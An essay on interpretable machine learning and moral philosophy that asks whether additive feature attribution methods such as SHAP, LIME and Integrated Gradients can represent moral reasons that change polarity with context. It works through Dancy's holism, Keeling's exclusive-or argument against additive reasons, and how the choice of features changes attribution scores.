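# Can attribution methods explain judgments in which a reason changes sides with context?

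## Decisions, features and what an attribution method reports

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Given a model and a case, a technique lists the case's features, which are the inputs or described aspects that the output may depend on, and gives each one a signed score. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The list is easiest to read when every feature has a fixed polarity, meaning it always counts for the outcome or always against it. Moral considerations often have no fixed polarity. Pleasure usually counts for an act, as when children will enjoy a picnic, but pleasure in another person's pain counts against it, so a crowd's enjoyment of a beating makes the beating worse.

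Suppose a model rates described acts from 0 (wrong) to 1 (permissible), and an attribution method gives "the crowd enjoys it" a score of −0.2. The negative sign doesn't show whether pleasure counts against an act in other cases. The model might lower its rating for pleasure everywhere, raise it for pleasure in almost every other case, or respond little to pleasure and pain unless both are present.

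Contributory principles in ethics resemble an attribution method's signed list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that actions have many relevant features, some in favour and some against, and that these principles specify what each feature contributes but not how the contributions add up. Attribution scores do add up, by construction, but they leave open whether a contribution measured in one case will hold in the next. Holists about reasons, who think that a reason in one case may be no reason or an opposite reason in another, would expect many contributions not to hold.

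### From a model to a list of scores

A model here is a function f that takes a case x = (x₁, …, x_d), with one value for each of d features, and returns a number f(x), such as a probability of default, an admission score or a rating of an act. It may be a neural network, a set of decision trees or a one-line formula. Measuring what a feature contributes requires knowing what f would return without it, but most models cannot run with an input missing. A reference (or baseline), which is another case or a set of cases, supplies a substitute value.

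A coalition value function v gives, for any set S of features, the output when the features in S have their actual values and the reference supplies the others, minus the output at the reference. It is zero when S is empty and f(x) minus the reference output when S contains every feature. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the choice of v as often the most consequential one in this kind of attribution.

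The Shapley value divides v among the features. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Put the features in some order, switch them one at a time from the reference value to the actual value, and note how much each switch changes v. Feature i's Shapley value is the average of its change over all d! orders:

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

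Here N is the set of all features. The second bracket is the difference that i makes to the set S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N), the output minus the reference output.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
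- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, each score is the same weighted sum of the two separate scores.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the additive model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where the three features are independent and each averages zero. For the case (1, 1, 1), switching x₃ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output whether it is switched first, second or last, so its average over all orders is also 3. The scores for the three features are 1, 2 and 3, and they sum to 6, which is f(1, 1, 1) minus the reference output of 0. For any linear model with coefficients βᵢ and averages μᵢ, the score of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so even in a linear model the sign of a score depends on the reference as well as the coefficient.

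The formula does not require an additive model. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ with the case (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). Switching either feature alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, and then switching the other adds 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2, and the scores sum to 1 as required. The additive model ½x₁ + ½x₂ gets the same scores for this case, but the two models differ at (1, 0), where the product returns 0 and the additive model returns 1/2.

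The same holds for models that people fit in practice. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, explains a random forest that predicts house values in Boston districts. A random forest averages many decision trees and is not additive. The average prediction is 22.29, and the prediction for one district is 18.25. The largest scores for that district are −2.23 for the number of rooms and −1.25 for the pupil–teacher ratio. The average plus all six scores comes to 18.62, which is 0.37 above the model's prediction. The difference is sampling error. The chapter's code draws 400 random orders, each with one random reference row, and those rows happened to have a lower average prediction than the full set.

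### SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients

SHAP applies the Shapley value to models. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. They consider all explanations of the form φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The explanation must match the model's output for the case. An absent feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every set stays the same or grows, the feature's score must not fall. An exact calculation for d features needs 2^d sets, so Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by weighted linear regression over sets. Its weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to match the model's output at the reference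 and at the case.

LIME also fits a linear model, but differs in what it fits. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) start from the case, remove random subsets of its features, and run the model on each altered copy. They weight each copy by its closeness to the original, with weights that fall exponentially with squared distance. They then fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients, which are the scores. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu; "sneeze" and "headache" count for the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. They concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the user can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's usual weights do not yield Shapley values, so its scores may not sum to the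 output.

Integrated Gradients suits models with a slope at nearly every point, such as neural networks. The slope at the case itself is a poor guide, because an output can rise and then level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x accounts for the whole change in output since x = 0. Their remedy is to travel in a straight line from a baseline x′ (a black image, say) to the case x and accumulate the slope on the way:

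IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). The literature on gradients calls this property completeness, and it is the same requirement as efficiency. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) holds that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Completeness does give scores the same unit as f, since a score of −0.2 subtracts 0.2 from a total that must equal f(x) − f(x′).

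Completeness does not settle how to divide the total among the features. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), the baseline (0, 0) and the case (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the entire change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the case. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Both lists are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves consider a preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective". A complete list also does not justify predictions about nearby cases. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, stress that a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature will increase the output.

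### Two ways to replace an absent feature

When the reference is a whole population, an attribution method can fill in the absent features in two ways. Interventional replacement draws their values from the population without regard to the features that are present. Conditional replacement draws them only from members who share the present features' values. The two give the same scores if the features are independent of one another, but otherwise the scores can differ even in the simplest model.

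Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, a model that ignores x₂. In their data the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. For the case (1, 1) the expected outputs are:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
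| both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional replacement, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, which raises the expected output, and each feature scores 1/4. Under interventional replacement, x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. Both methods satisfy the dummy property, because it concerns v, and the conditional v does vary with x₂. But most people who ask about a model want an input that the model ignores to score zero, and Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional replacement is the right notion. The inputs cause the program's output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world.

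The objection is that interventional replacement runs the model on cases that never occur. In the example, it needs the output at (1, 0), which has probability zero. Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model of loan default on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top features to their averages one by one. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. The test favours that ranking by design, because for a linear model the interventional score measures exactly the effect of moving a feature to its average. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and used the scores to look for the 40. The conditional ranking recovered more of them, because it spreads credit over correlated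 genes that one fitted model may not have used.

Both conditional and interventional Shapley values are used in practice, and the name SHAP can refer to either. Lundberg and Lee define their scores conditionally but approximate them by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to interventional replacement. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, while the textbook chapter on the Boston forest finds the interventional form closer to many software defaults.

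Interventional scores are the better fit for testing whether a consideration reverses its polarity within a model, because that is a question about the model. In moral cases, however, these scores can depend on incoherent descriptions. If the method keeps "the crowd enjoys his pain" but replaces "he is in pain" with a value from another case, the result may describe enjoyment of a pain that nobody feels, and the model's output for that description still goes into the average.

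### Why, what would change it, and whether it was right

Readers may interpret a list of scores as showing why the model gave this output, what would change it, or whether it was justified.

Attribution comes closest to explaining the "why", if the word is read narrowly. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) defines an explanation as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a conclusion, and says it should let an observer determine how far a given input influenced the result. A complete list of attributions does some of this, relative to its reference. It accounts for the difference between the Boston forest's prediction of 18.25 and the average of 22.29, but does not describe the steps of the computation.

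Attribution methods have a poor record of identifying what would change a model's output. American law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and many lenders choose these by SHAP or LIME score. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, built such notices, with up to four features each, for three public credit datasets. With a logistic regression on one dataset, 77.3% of the SHAP notices and 92.7% of the LIME notices named no feature whose change alone would have reversed the refusal. No method could have named one for every applicant, because only 41.0% could have won approval by changing a single feature and 22.2% had no route to approval at all. Even so, SHAP named one for only 22.7%. The scores do not distinguish features a person can change from those they can't, such as age. Applicants can also be misled about which way a feature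 needs to change. On another dataset, with a model built from decision trees, one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could win approval by changing income only if it fell by at least 581.

Whether the output was justified is a different kind of question. Philosophers separate normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to justify it and acts on; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* begins from that distinction. AI researchers draw a related distinction. According to a survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and may or may not do so by explaining how it was made. An attribution method might report that age contributed 40% towards a model's refusal of credit, but whether a lender may hold age against an applicant depends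 on law and ethics and can't be determined from the scores. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says of SHAP and LIME that feature contributions "do not automatically constitute legal or ethical justification".

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, goes further and argues that borrowers have a right to a justification, and that technical explanation alone is a "regulatory fiction". He observes that people ask a judge for facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not for the pattern of neurons that fired during deliberation. He is right that a list of weights is no substitute for that argument. But on his own account the scores are still useful, since a borrower who learns that the model counts age has something to contest. He also suggests that language models could in principle write the justifications, but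 warns that they may invent facts. Another risk is that a justification written afterwards can be sound in every line and still have no connection with the features that moved the output. Only evidence about the model itself would reveal the mismatch.

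## Reasons that count for an act in one case and against it in another

Holism about reasons in its current form comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. It combines two claims, which Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, quotes from an essay Dancy published in 2000. The first is that a reason in one situation "may alter or lose its polarity in another". The second is that the reasons in a case need not combine "in any simply additive way". Neither claim entails the other, because a reason could change sides between cases even if the reasons in each case added up, and reasons could combine non-additively even if each one always kept its side. An additive attribution gives each feature one sign and sums the scores, so both claims affect how to interpret it.

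Dancy uses holism to argue for moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. Critics reply that principles can have exceptions built in. For example, pleasure changes sides under the principle "Pleasure counts for an act unless it is malicious, and then it counts against." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a reading of Kant on which someone's happiness counts for an act when it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. The critics' reply also applies to a trained model, which is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Holism can be true of the considerations the model responds to even though a complete formula for its responses exists.

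### Facts, reasons and the verdict

Berker separates three levels in the picture of morality that Dancy and many of his opponents share. The underlying level contains the non-normative facts about an act, such as that it gives someone pleasure. The contributory level contains the reasons those facts provide, each with a polarity and a weight. The overall level contains the verdict that the act is right or wrong. Dancy's claim about polarity concerns the step from facts to reasons, and his claim about addition concerns the step from reasons to the verdict. Berker calls the rule for the second step the combinatorial function. It is additive if it adds the weights of the reasons for each act, subtracts the weights of the reasons against, and compares the totals.

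A simple utilitarian theory allows no variation at either step. Pleasure always counts for an act and pain against it, each in proportion to its amount, and the right act is the one with the highest total. W. D. Ross, in his 1930 list of basic duties, allowed some variation. Berker reads him as holding that breaking a promise always counts against an act, but that how much depends on the circumstances. Dancy allows far more variation. He denies that any finite formula, additive or not, can derive verdicts from reasons, and Berker argues that this leaves him without a coherent notion of a reason.

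With the levels apart, four kinds of context dependence come into view, and Dancy's examples do not all belong to the same kind.

In the mildest cases, context changes only a reason's weight. A woman's need for help is a reason to help her, and it may be a stronger reason for a passer-by if no one else is around. Being the only other person there is not a further reason to help, since it would give the passer-by no reason to help if she were in no trouble. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard University seminar handout on Dancy's work, lists his terms for such circumstances. An intensifier strengthens a reason that another fact provides, and an attenuator weakens it.

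A circumstance can also remove a reason. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but Dancy holds that it is no reason at all if she stole the book from a library. The theft is a disabler, because it stops the borrowing from being a reason. An enabler is a circumstance that must be present for something else to be a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the parallel case of a coerced promise, where the coercion may not be a reason to do anything but still prevents the promise from being one. The borrowed book supports only half of Dancy's claim about polarity, because the reason to return the book disappears but does not become a reason to keep it.

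Sadistic pleasure is supposed to be a case where a reason fully reverses. When someone tortures a cat for fun, Dancy's followers say, his pleasure counts against the act. A utilitarian can answer that the pleasure still counts in favour but the cat's pain outweighs it, and can explain the contrary feeling as disgust at the torturer rather than a judgement of the act. Both sides agree that the act is wrong, so the argument has to rest on a comparison with the same torture carried out with indifference. Torture with enjoyment is worse than that if the pleasure has reversed, and slightly better if the cat's pain merely outweighs it. Most people would probably accept that it is worse.

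The clearest reversals concern belief. Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism describes someone who knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to him, that is now a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy argues that if reasons for belief behave like this, it would be strange for moral reasons to work differently. The Harvard handout questions whether reasons for belief do behave this way, because many theories of knowledge deny that how things look is a basic reason for belief.

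In the remaining kind of context dependence, each reason keeps its weight, but their combined weight is no longer the sum. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair imagines a bridge with a $25 toll, and a cinema and a restaurant on the far side. If the film is worth 20 and the dinner 15, neither alone justifies the toll, but together they are worth 35, which does. Now suppose that the film and the only sitting for dinner are at the same time. The film and the dinner still have weights of 20 and 15 as reasons to cross, but together they are no stronger than one of them alone, so crossing is no longer worth the toll.

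John Horty's example of heat and rain is the standard case against additive reasons, but it is hard to tell whether a reason changes sides in it. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain. Both together may be a weaker reason not to run than either alone, perhaps because heat is less of a burden in the rain. Suppose that each alone counts 3 against running and that the two together count 2. Horty's explanation does not fully account for the 2, because even if rain reduced the weight of heat to zero, the rain itself would still count 3. The total could be 2 because each reason weakens the other from 3 to 1. Heat could instead change sides, so that on a wet day warmth counts 1 in favour of running and rain still counts 3 against. Or both weights could stay at 3 and combine by a rule other than addition. All three accounts give the same totals, so the totals cannot show which is correct.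 An AI model also provides only totals, because it takes in a description and returns a number without listing any reasons in between.

Someone can accept that reasons vary with context and still hold that they add up within each case. Tucker (2022) defends such a position in *A Holist Balance Scale*, in which we weigh reasons against each other but their weights depend on the context.

### Arguments from paired cases

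Moral philosophers often test whether a factor matters by describing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to argue against the view that killing is worse than letting die. In one case, a man drowns his cousin. In the other, a man arrives intending to drown his cousin, finds the cousin already drowning, and watches. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and so cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

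In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan objected that arguments comparing two cases that differ in only one factor assume additivity without defending it. If the moral status of an act is the sum of what each factor contributes, the comparison shows what that factor contributes in every case. Otherwise, it shows only what the factor does in that context, and the factor may have a different effect in another.

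A small formula shows how the inference can fail. Let k be 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, let m be 1 if the agent acts from malice and 0 if not, and let the wrongness of the act be the larger of k and m. Both of Rachels's men act from malice, so m is 1 and the wrongness is 1 whether the man kills his cousin or lets him die. In a pair of cases without malice, such as those at the bedside, killing has a wrongness of 1 and letting die a wrongness of 0, so the distinction matters there even though it made no difference in the drownings. The drowning cases are consistent with this formula, though few people would accept it as a moral theory.

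The objection applies equally to a pair of cases in which the factor does make a difference, and to an experiment in which a researcher deletes one sentence from a description and reruns a model. The experiment shows how the deletion affects the output for that description. Extending the result to other descriptions requires evidence that the effect is stable.

Giving up additivity has drawbacks. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling says additivity is attractive partly because it is simple, fits the experience of being pulled in two directions, and supports the use of paired cases. Berker reports that Kagan himself thought that without additivity it seems out of place to speak of the separate "contributions" of factors at all.

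### Why no fixed weights can represent an exclusive-or

Keeling gives a formal argument against additivity. He describes a situation by a list of factors, and gives each factor xᵢ the value 1 if it obtains and −1 if it does not. Each factor also has a weight wᵢ that does not depend on which other factors obtain. The weight is positive if the factor's presence counts for the act and negative if its presence counts against. With a weak threshold, one ought to act if and only if the sum Σwᵢxᵢ is at least 0; with a strict threshold, the sum must be more than 0. "Ought" here means that acting is permissible, not that it is required. Because an absent factor has the value −1, if a toothache counts for going to the dentist, its absence counts against going just as strongly.

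In his first example, a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth has one switch in London and one in Chicago, and it explodes if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up. Two villains, neither aware of the other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight, and guards stand in their way. People ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards. If both do, the switches end in the same position and nothing happens. Let x₁ be the London villain's success and x₂ the Chicago villain's. With the weak threshold, the weights have to meet four conditions:

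1. Both succeed, so no panic: w₁ + w₂ < 0.
2. Only the London villain succeeds, so panic: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.
3. Only the Chicago villain succeeds, so panic: −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.
4. Neither succeeds, so no panic: −w₁ − w₂ < 0.

Adding conditions 1 and 4 cancels the weights on the left and leaves 0 < 0, which is false, so no pair of weights meets all four conditions. A strict threshold does not help, because conditions 2 and 3 then require sums greater than 0, and adding them gives 0 > 0.

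A biconditional case, in which one ought to act if both factors obtain or neither does, fails in the same way. Keeling reads heat and rain as a case of this kind, so that one ought to run on a day with both or neither:

1. Heat and rain, so run: w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0.
2. Heat only, so don't run: w₁ − w₂ < 0.
3. Rain only, so don't run: −w₁ + w₂ < 0.
4. Neither, so run: −w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.

Here conditions 2 and 3 add up to 0 < 0. This reading goes beyond Horty's words, which describe the combination only as a weaker reason not to run. Nair makes it plausible by supposing that heat alone and rain alone are each just enough to make running a mistake, so a weaker reason may not be enough. If heat and rain together still make it wrong to run, fixed weights can give every verdict. With weights of −1 and a strict threshold, one ought to run only when it is neither hot nor raining. But fixed weights cannot make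 heat and rain together a weaker reason than either alone.

Adding a constant b to the sum, as most linear models in machine learning do, does not help either. In the bomb case, conditions 1 and 4 then add up to 2b < 0, while conditions 2 and 3 add up to 2b ≥ 0, and these cannot both be true. If the four situations are drawn as the corners of a square, a weighted sum divides the square with a straight line. The two corners that call for panic are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. Computer scientists have known this since Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work on simple neural networks in the 1960s.

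The proof shows that, for these two factors, fixed weights and addition cannot both be right, but it leaves open which of Dancy's claims is true. An additive holist can keep the addition and let the weights vary, giving the Chicago villain's success a weight of 0 and the London villain's a weight of 1 when the Chicago villain fails and −1 when he succeeds. The sums are then −1 when both villains succeed, 1 when only one does, and −1 when neither does, as the case requires. On this account, the London villain's success is a reason that changes polarity. Someone who insists on fixed polarity can instead describe the same verdicts as a non-additive combination.

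### Cases that need both reasons and cases that need only one

Few moral problems resemble the bomb case, so Keeling's main argument concerns more ordinary cases, in which the reasons do seem to add together. The argument has two premises.

The first premise is that conjunctive and disjunctive cases both exist. In a conjunctive case, one ought to act only if two factors both hold. For example, someone waiting in a pub for a secret agent knows that she will wear a grey trenchcoat and a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament badge. Neither is enough to identify her on its own, but the two together are. In a disjunctive case, either factor is enough, and so are both together. For example, a man with money to spare has promised his grandmother to give to homeless people, and giving would also be kind. Either the promise or the kindness would be sufficient reason for him to give.

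Besides giving examples, Keeling argues that the existence of disjunctive and conjunctive cases is hard to deny. Anyone who denies that disjunctive cases exist has to explain why two sufficient reasons never occur together. The obvious explanation is that one disables the other, but then their weights are not independent. Without conjunctive cases, adding weights would lose its main point, because a simpler rule, "act if there is a sufficient reason", would cover every remaining case.

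The second premise is that the additive model can represent disjunctive cases only if it cannot represent conjunctive ones. This is a theorem. With both weights equal to 1, the sums are as follows:

| Factors that obtain | Sum | Weak threshold (≥ 0) | Strict threshold (> 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | ought | ought |
| only one | 0 | ought | ought not |
| neither | −2 | ought not | ought not |

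The weak threshold gives the disjunctive pattern and the strict threshold gives the conjunctive one. No choice of weights lets either threshold produce both patterns. A disjunctive case under the strict threshold requires w₁ − w₂ > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ > 0, which add up to the contradiction 0 > 0. A conjunctive case under the weak threshold requires w₁ − w₂ < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ < 0, which add up to the contradiction 0 < 0. Keeling concludes that with either threshold, there are cases the additive model cannot represent.

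Because an absent factor is coded as −1, one present factor and one absent factor produce a tie, and the threshold determines the verdict. Keeling also considers coding an absent factor as 0. The strict threshold then handles disjunctive cases, since any positive weight is enough, but not conjunctive ones, which would require w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ > 0, an impossible combination. The weak threshold handles neither, because the sum is 0 when no factor obtains, and 0 already counts as "ought". Replacing exact weights with ranges does not solve the problem either. If each weight lies between 0.5 and 1, a rule that permits the act when some choice of weights favours it yields only disjunctive cases, and a rule that requires every choice to favour it yields only conjunctive ones.

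A constant works better here than in the bomb case. Keeling rejects it partly because, when absent factors are coded as −1, conjunctive cases need a negative constant and disjunctive cases a positive one, and he sees no principled way to switch between them. If absent factors are coded as 0, however, a constant of −1.5 works for both. Two factors with weights of 1 must both be present for the sum to exceed 0, while either of two factors with weights of 2 is enough alone. Keeling accepts that a constant solves the problem under this coding, but also objects that nothing in ordinary deliberation corresponds to a constant, so it amounts to "one reason too many".

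That objection seems weak, because a constant can represent an ordinary reason that is present in every case, such as the toll on Nair's bridge. The pub example has one too, since any given stranger is unlikely to be the agent. Keeling restricts his theorem to cases in which such background reasons balance out, and he sees no obvious reason to think they don't in his examples, but in the pub they plainly don't. In practice, people use additive models with a constant and code an absent reason as 0, so the dilemma has much less force against these models than the exclusive-or proof does.

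The argument against additivity regains some force from pairs of cases that share the same two factors. Keeling imagines a court asking a witness about two defendants who may have entered a bank. If the court asks whether he saw both enter, he ought to say yes only if he did. If it asks whether he saw at least one, either sighting is enough. Each sighting's weight must therefore be insufficient in the first case and sufficient in the second, which is impossible for a fixed weight, even with a constant added. But the question also differs between the cases, and anyone describing them would naturally list it as a further factor. A defender of additivity can go further and say that the real reason to answer yes was that the answer would be honest, and that neither sighting was itself the reason.

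### Which features should describe the case?

Atomists hold that a genuine reason counts on the same side in every case where it occurs. When a reason seems to switch sides, they reply that someone has described the case in the wrong terms. This reply takes several forms, and each would give a model or its auditor a different list of features.

One way an atomist can respond is to enlarge the reason. According to the Harvard University handout, an atomist can say that the full reason to return the book was that I borrowed from you a book that you rightfully own, not just that I borrowed it from you. Likewise, the reason to keep a promise is that I freely promised. In terms of features, the atomist replaces "borrowed from her" and "she stole it" with the single feature "borrowed from its rightful owner". When the lender is a thief, that feature is absent, so the theft doesn't disable any reason.

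Dancy objects that enlarging the reason in this way confuses a reason with the conditions for its being one. My promise is what counts in favour of doing what I promised, and the fact that nobody forced me to make it only allows the promise to count. The combination of the two guarantees only that it contains a reason. He adds that the enlarging has no obvious end, since after duress we would have to rule out immoral promises, and then other exceptions. The handout replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his examples. For anyone choosing features, the length of the list matters more than the dispute over what counts as a reason, because a model's outputs are the same whether or not the absence of duress "favours" keeping a promise. As a composite feature takes in more conditions, fewer cases share it, and a feature that occurs in only one case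 cannot be compared across contexts.

Another form of the reply allows reversals, but only for reasons that derive from more basic ones. Roger Crisp takes the basic reasons to be virtues, so the fact that an act is just, honest or generous always counts in its favour. Promising, borrowing and giving pleasure matter only when they make an act honest, just or kind, so whether they count in its favour may vary. Keeling grants that this reply handles the bomb case. The ultimate reason to panic is that everyone is about to die, and a villain's success is a reason only when it leads to that. Nair treats heat and rain similarly. He argues that, on any plausible theory, the mere fact that it is hot is not a basic reason against running, though theories disagree about what the basic reason is.

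The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this a general policy. Happiness seems to make things better in a virtuous person and worse in a vicious one, but he replies that what matters is whether people get what they deserve. He treats additivity as a constraint on how to describe values rather than a discovery about them, so when a list of values doesn't add up, he thinks the list should change.

In his example, suppose virtue and happiness are each coded as 1 or −1, and desert is 1 when they match and −1 when they don't. Desert is then the product of the other two values, so a biconditional that no weights on virtue and happiness could represent becomes a sum with a single term. The interaction is now part of the definition of desert. Anyone who records that a person "gets what she deserves", or that "the bomb will explode", has already combined the facts that the additive model could not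 combine. If human annotators fill in such a feature before the case is given to a model, attribution scores can show how the model uses their judgement, but not how they reached it. If virtue, happiness and desert are all listed as features, only four of the eight combinations of values are possible, and an attribution method that switches features one at a time would run the model on the impossible ones.

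Ultimate reasons also explain less than the simple additive model did. Nair proposes that only non-derivative reasons add up. But the restaurant gives a non-derivative reason to eat there, the cinema gives one to watch the film, and neither is a reason to cross the bridge. His principle therefore cannot explain why a film worth 20 and a dinner worth 15 together justify a toll of 25, which was the case that made addition attractive.

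It is also doubtful that the virtues always count in favour of an act. Dancy says that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without being any better for it. Keeling gives two cases involving honesty and justice, which Crisp takes to be ultimate reasons. In the first, a witness should testify against someone who plotted against the state only if the testimony would be both honest and just, since the state may be illegitimate. In the second, a student learns that the examiners have swapped his low mark with his friend's high one. The honesty of telling his friend is sufficient reason to do it, and so is the justice of telling him. Keeling admits that defenders can always dispute such examples, and nobody can settle the matter without an agreed list of ultimate reasons. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) includes Cullity's account of a middle position, weak particularism,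 on which some considerations change sides and others do not. Dancy has conceded that a few reasons may never change sides, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain.

The last reply keeps the simple features and adds a list of exceptions. It starts from a worry about holism. If anything can be a reason in the right context, the colour of someone's shoelaces appears to have the same moral standing as pain. Dancy answers that some reasons "arrive switched on". Pain counts against an act by default, and something else has to explain why only when it counts in favour, for instance as part of athletic achievement. Chappell's (2005) review of Dancy's book, also titled *Ethics without Principles*, suggests that even explanations of single events rely on such defaults. "I gave him chloroform" explains why a man fell asleep because chloroform usually sends people to sleep, even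 though another drug could have cancelled or reversed the effect.

McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, doubt that the distinction between default reasons and others marks any deep fact. Suppose that pleasure is a reason unless it is sadistic. We can say that pleasure is a default reason that sadism defeats, or that pleasure is a reason only when enabled by the absence of sadism, in which case it is not a default reason. McKeever and Ridge argue that these are two ways of stating the same view. They think a merely practical version of the distinction may survive, in which people treat some considerations as reasons until something shows otherwise. This practical version is enough for choosing a list of features. The list would start with pain, pleasure and promises, and leave out shoelaces. Each known defeater would be a separate feature, so that a reversal appears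 as an interaction between two features instead of being hidden inside a composite one.

Two notations for one view can produce different attributions. Let p be 1 if an act gives pleasure and s be 1 if the pleasure is sadistic, and let a model return p(1 − s), which counts pleasure unless it is sadistic. For an innocent pleasure the output is 1. With a reference of p = 0 and s = 0, pleasure gets a Shapley value of 1 and sadism gets 0. Suppose we instead record the absence of sadism, as n = 1 − s. The same function is now written pn, and an innocent pleasure has p = 1 and n = 1. If the reference again sets both features to 0, pleasure and the absence of sadism get 1/2 each, as in any product of two features. The score for pleasure halves because setting the second feature to 0 now means that sadism is present rather than absent.

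## What a single signed score can mean when a feature reverses

When pleasure counts for some acts and against others, a score of +0.05 for pleasure in a particular case is hard to interpret. It might be the effect pleasure has when nothing else is relevant, the difference it makes given everything else about the act, or its share of a total, which need not match either of the other two. Philosophers face a similar choice when they try to define what it means for a consideration to count in favour of an act, and Berker argues that particularists cannot use any of the available definitions.

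### Four conceptions of a reason

Berker describes particularists as combining holism with the view that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. He argues that holism rules out two conceptions of a reason and that denying such a formula rules out two more.

On the isolation conception, a consideration is a reason for an act if the act would be right whenever that consideration was the only morally relevant one. Lying is a reason against an act, on this view, because a lie is wrong when nothing else is morally relevant. Since this test doesn't depend on the case at hand, it implies that lying counts against an act in every context, which holists deny.

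The removal conception does refer to the case. It defines a reason for an act as a consideration whose removal, with every other relevant feature unchanged, would make the act less right. Berker notes some practical difficulties, since rightness would have to come in degrees and most considerations are hard to remove cleanly. Pleasure is one of the easier ones, because we can imagine the act being less pleasant and ask whether it becomes less right. Holists have the deeper objection that removing one consideration can change what the others count for. In Dancy's example, friendship is part of what makes a favour for a friend good, but the same favour for someone who is not a friend might be even better. By the removal test, the friendship would then count against the favour, though Dancy thinks it counts for it. Berker grants that this reading is controversial, but holists still need to allow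 for cases with that structure, and the removal conception excludes them by definition.

On the right-making conception, a reason for an act contributes positively to the act's being right. Suppose two reasons have weights r₁ and r₂, which are positive for reasons in favour of the act and negative for reasons against it. If the total case for the act is r₁ + r₂, each reason's contribution is clear. It is still clear if the total is r₁³ + r₂, because cubing a number keeps its sign. But if the total is r₁² + r₂ and r₁ is −2, the first reason adds 4 to the case for the act even though it is a reason against it. If the total is r₁ × r₂, the effect of each reason depends on the sign of the other.

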